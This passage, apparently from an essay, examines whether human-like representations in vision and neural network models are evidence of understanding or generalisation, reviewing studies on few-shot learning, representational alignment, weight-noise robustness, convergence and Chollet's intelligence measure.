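To find out whether networks rely on patterns that people can't see, the researchers altered pictures until a trained network misclassified them, then relabelled them with the network's wrong answers. A picture that looked like a dog to any person might now have the label "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures, nearly all of which looked mislabelled, and it did far better than chance when tested on ordinary pictures with correct labels. The invisible patterns that had led the first network to classify altered pictures as cats must therefore also occur in ordinary pictures of cats.

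The result shows that a pattern can be invisible to people and still predict the label, but not that it would predict the label everywhere. Buckner suggested in 2020 that some of these patterns may be artefacts of how networks process pictures, while others may be real structure that people haven't noticed. To tell them apart, researchers could photograph the same animals with different cameras and save the files in different formats. If a pattern disappears, it probably came from the camera or the file format. If it remains and still predicts the animal, we have less reason to dismiss it just because we can't see it.

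Features that people recognise can also be unreliable. Freiesleben mentions a well-known case from 2016 in which a network told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Its creators had deliberately chosen training pictures that would teach it this shortcut. People easily recognise snow, but the network would have called a husky in snow a wolf. Someone who can name a dimension therefore still has to find out whether it is reliable in new conditions.

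### Do human-like vision models learn more from less?

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, asked whether representational similarity to people helps a network learn from a few examples. They began with a theory about a teacher and a student who have seen the same objects. The teacher sees a new object and can describe it only by answering questions such as "Is it more like the cup or the spoon?" If the two judge similarity differently, some of the answers will mislead the student. Let ε be the share of comparisons on which they disagree. The useful information in each answer, in bits, is then at most

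C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

With 10% disagreement, C is about 0.53, so the student needs about 1.9 times as many answers as one who always agrees with the teacher. With 30% disagreement it needs about 8.4 times as many, and with 50% no number of answers is enough. With 90% it again needs only about 1.9 times as many, because a student who knows that most answers are the wrong way round can reverse them. The theory therefore predicts a U-shape, with the best learning at high and low agreement.

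However, the student at 90% disagreement mostly reverses our judgements, so its view of the objects is still closely tied to ours. A representation unrelated to ours would disagree on about half the comparisons, at the bottom of the U. The theory also concerns learning from a teacher who judges similarity as people do. A network at the bottom would gain nothing from that teacher, but it might still learn a great deal by studying the objects directly.

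Sucholutsky and Griffiths then compared 491 vision models with more than 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. The most human-like models learned best from a few examples, and the least human-like did better than those in the middle. The pattern was similar on pictures that differ from ordinary photographs. The table gives average accuracy for groups of five models, using one of the study's three measures of human likeness.

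| Test pictures | Most human-like | Closest to average | Least human-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs that often fool networks | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

These gaps are large, but each group contains only five models, and more human-like models may simply be better in general. After the researchers adjusted for accuracy on ordinary pictures, the U-shaped measure still correlated positively with these scores, but most of the correlations were only about 0.15 to 0.25. Likeness was better at predicting learning from one example per class, where it accounted for about 20% of the variation, so it is a useful but limited clue.

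The experiment also doesn't confirm the theory's explanation for the left side of the U. The theory places the lowest point at 50% agreement, but the researchers measured distance from the models' average, which may not be 50%. They report that every model in the BEiT family had very low likeness and learned well from few examples. The good results at the low end may be due in large part to how that family was built and trained.

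Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that likeness is often sufficient for these benefits but not necessary. The BEiT models support the claim that it is not necessary. "Sufficient" is too strong if it means that likeness guarantees good learning, since the study found a correlation with many exceptions. The correlation was weaker for pictures of clothing, and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look least like the photographs used to measure likeness. The researchers add that human representations may not help at all with problems such as protein folding or drug design, where a system should instead match the laws of its subject.

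### Making a vision model more human-like

A correlation doesn't show whether human likeness improves a model or just tends to occur in good ones. Researchers can test this by making a model more human-like and seeing what changes. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) did this using a task in which people choose the odd one out of three pictures.

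The researchers started with 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people and adjusted a large vision model, the teacher, to make similar choices. The teacher's choices matched people's 61.7% of the time, close to the limit of about 67% set by people's disagreements with one another. The researchers then trained other models to match the teacher's choices on ten million new sets of three pictures.

To check the result, the researchers collected new choices from 473 people. The original models had done worst on sets of three very different things, where they agreed with people 36% to 57% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. After training, agreement rose to between 66% and 69%. Yet the model with the lowest original score agreed with people more than 80% of the time when two of the three pictures came from the same class. A single score for likeness would therefore hide that a model can closely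 resemble people in how it separates classes but hardly at all in how it relates them.

One of the original models placed lizards near some plants and fruits, apparently because their textures, colours or backgrounds were similar. After training, it placed them near other animals. This helps when the model is given one lizard as its example of an animal and has to recognise other animals. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested learning from one example per class on ten collections of pictures, and accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons. On the photographs that networks often misclassify, it rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

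These gains are better evidence than a correlation, but part of them may have come from the teacher's other knowledge. The teacher had learned from a huge collection of pictures with text, and the comparisons are between each model before and after training. In the preprint of the same title, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) describe a control in which models learn from the same teacher without the adjustment to human choices. The difference between those models and the human-aligned ones would measure the value of human likeness.

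The tests also used categories that people had chosen, such as breeds of pet and types of flower. A model that relates things as people do has an obvious advantage in learning such categories, but it might have none in predicting which plants contain a certain chemical. Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that human judgement has flaws and contradictions, so perfect agreement with it may not always be desirable.

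### The same answers from different representations

If good performance required one particular representation, then a system that performed as well as people would have to resemble them. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show that it doesn't. They studied a simple network that multiplies its input x by one table of weights, W₁, to get its internal activity, and then multiplies this by a second table, W₂, to get its output. For any table Q that has an inverse,

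(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x

The networks on the left and right give the same output for every input but have different internal activity. Braun and colleagues changed a network's internal activity in this way so that its representations of a set of items formed the shape of an elephant. They also trained a more realistic network on handwritten digits, then changed its activity for 1,024 pictures to resemble two elephants. The network still put every training picture in the same class as before.

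They next asked what might push networks towards a representation that reflects the task. Low error on new data and resistance to noise in the input weren't enough, because networks with almost arbitrary representations could have both. Resistance to noise in the weights did make a difference.

A network with one internal number shows part of the reason. Suppose it has to repeat its input. It can do this with two weights of 1, or with a weight of 10 followed by one of 0.1, since both pairs multiply to 1. If the input is 1 and every weight has a random error of about 0.01, the output will typically be off by about 0.014 with the first pair and about 0.1 with the second. The second pair does worse because the error in the small weight is multiplied by the internal number, which is about 10.

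Among the simple networks that Braun and colleagues analysed, those least affected by noise in their weights have the smallest total of squared internal activity and squared output weights. In those networks, the training data determine how similar the representations of any two items are, which rules out the elephant. The proof covers only these simple networks, though simulations of more realistic networks gave similar results.

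Connections in the brain are unreliable, which could explain some of the likeness between brains and machines. A brain and a network that both had to cope with noisy connections might develop similar representations of the same task. Likeness would then be evidence that a system can tolerate damage to its parts. It would be weaker evidence of how well the system handles new cases, since two networks can handle them equally well with very different representations.

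Braun and colleagues also found that networks with similar representations can do different things. This is compatible with the proof by Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, that representational similarity is sufficient for functional similarity, though not necessary. They count two representations as similar if they contain the same information about the input, and they compare what an ideal reader could get out of each, while Braun and colleagues examine what a particular network actually does. Two clerks with identical ledgers could answer the same questions, even if one always adds the columns and the other always subtracts them. Likeness can therefore show at most what information a system has available, and testers still have to check what it uses.

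### Are capable systems converging?

These small networks may not capture every pressure towards likeness. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that networks trained for different goals and on different kinds of data are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". They found, for instance, that better language models tend to match vision models more closely in which items they represent as similar. If the hypothesis is right and people's representations are close to that shared model, an unfamiliar representation might mean that a system still has something to learn.

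The second condition matters because networks could converge with one another and still differ from people. Networks also learn largely from human writing and photographs, so they may converge because they share a source. A stronger test would use data that people had little part in selecting, such as readings from sensors on the sea floor.

Some later findings suggest that any convergence is partial. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) compared people's odd-one-out choices with those of a network trained to classify photographs. They summarised the network's choices with 70 dimensions and people's with 68. Many of the network's dimensions looked familiar, such as "round", "green" or "related to food". But most human dimensions concerned what a thing is, while the network's more often concerned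 how it looks or a mix of both.

Two experts also tried to say what kind of property each dimension tracked. They marked about 9% of the network's dimensions and about 7% of the human ones as unclear. If having dimensions that are hard to describe were a sign of poor understanding, it would count against people too. The percentages are similar even though the two sets of dimensions differ in content, so whether people can name a system's dimensions is a poor guide to how closely the system resembles people.

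The answer can also depend on the level of processing. *MAME* reports that people and networks agree well on high-level features of pictures, as expected under the hypothesis, but differ in the early stages of vision.

How much models appear to converge also depends on the measure. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, compared 35 vision models trained on the same collection of pictures. Measures based on which pictures a model places close together clearly separated the models by design and training method. A looser measure, based on how well a weighted sum of one model's activity predicts another's, separated them less well, so someone using it could report more convergence among the same models. The study shows that training on the same data doesn't remove the differences between models, though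 it didn't test whether models become more alike as they improve.

### Chollet's human yardstick

François Chollet argues for an openly human-centred measure of intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He thinks skill at a single task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough data or built-in knowledge. He proposes measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets.

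The tester also has to choose a range of tasks. No method of learning does better than any other when averaged over every logically possible problem, so a test of intelligence over all problems would be useless. Chollet chooses human tasks because they are the ones we know and care about. To make the comparison fair, he wants tests to require only basic knowledge that people acquire early, such as how objects behave and how to count.

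This makes people the standard for which tasks matter and how quickly a system should learn them. It doesn't require the system to represent the tasks as people do, so it is compatible with the ability standard. Someone who mainly cared about predicting the weather could reasonably choose a different range of tasks.

ARC-AGI-3, the latest in a series of tests that began with Chollet's paper, applies this approach. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so a player must work out both the rules and the goal. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people can solve all the games.

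A score on such a test depends partly on the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. If a model solved 60% of the games with a plain harness and 95% with one that also kept notes for it, the higher score would measure the model and its harness together. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a system represents the games as people do, since it might have solved them using dimensions that nobody would recognise.

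### What likeness adds after a passed test

The evidence so far suggests that human likeness can be a useful sign in some subjects. How useful it is depends on what else we know. In an invented example, 100 of 200 systems generalise well. Human-like representations occur in 80% of those 100 and in 40% of the rest.

There are then 120 human-like systems, of which 80 (67%) generalise. Of the other 80 systems, 20 (25%) generalise. If we knew nothing else about a system, its likeness to humans would therefore be considerable evidence that it generalises.

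Suppose every system now takes a test on new cases. Of the systems that generalise, 95% pass, compared with 5% of those that don't, and human likeness doesn't affect either rate. Systems that generalise are then 19 times as likely to pass.

| | Generalise and pass | Don't generalise but pass | Chance that a system that passed generalises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 76 | 2 | 97% |
| Not human-like | 19 | 3 | 86% |

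The first test reduces the gap from 42 percentage points to 11, and a second, independent test of the same quality would reduce it to less than one point. Even human-like systems rarely generalise if they fail the first test. Only four of the 42 that fail it do, or about 10%.

These figures assume that the test works equally well on both kinds of system. Suppose instead that it uses cases people find natural, and that half of the human-like systems that don't generalise pass it anyway. Then 96 human-like systems would pass, and 76 of them, or 79%, would generalise. The figure for unfamiliar systems would still be 86%, so a pass would now leave us more confident in an unfamiliar system than in a human-like one.

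The starting figures would also depend on the subject. For everyday photographs, the work on vision models supports giving likeness some weight. For protein folding, nobody has shown that human-like representations are more common among systems that generalise, and they might be less common. Likeness matters most when there is no good test, for example when a system will face conditions that testers can't reproduce in advance.

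### Other reasons to want recognisable representations

Even if human likeness adds little to the evidence about understanding, people may have practical reasons to want it. A recognisable representation makes a system easier to check. Anyone who learns that a network is using snow to identify wolves knows to test it on a picture of a husky in snow. If the network uses a feature that people have no name for, testers may have to try many kinds of pictures before they find the ones it gets wrong.

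It also helps engineers correct a system. If they know about the snow, they can add pictures of huskies in snow and wolves on grass to the training data. They could also correct a fault in an unnamed dimension, but they would first have to work out which inputs affect that dimension and what else depends on it.

People can learn from a system more easily when they share its concepts. They can sometimes learn unfamiliar ones, as grandmasters did by studying AlphaZero's moves, but the grandmasters had to work from examples without any explanation. Sucholutsky and Griffiths imagine a sixteenth-century alchemist watching a modern chemist demonstrate a reaction. The alchemist would probably learn little, because the two represent the same materials so differently. Yet the chemist understands the reaction better, and an alchemist who judged the chemist by likeness to himself would wrongly conclude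 that the chemist understood it less.

Human-like representations also have drawbacks. A system that copies human judgements can copy human prejudices too, and these may be hard to notice because they look normal to us. Testers can also stop checking a dimension too soon because it has a familiar name.

These reasons concern what people need from a system. A hospital could sensibly prefer a diagnostic program that its doctors can check to a slightly more accurate one that they can't, even if the rejected program had a better understanding of disease.
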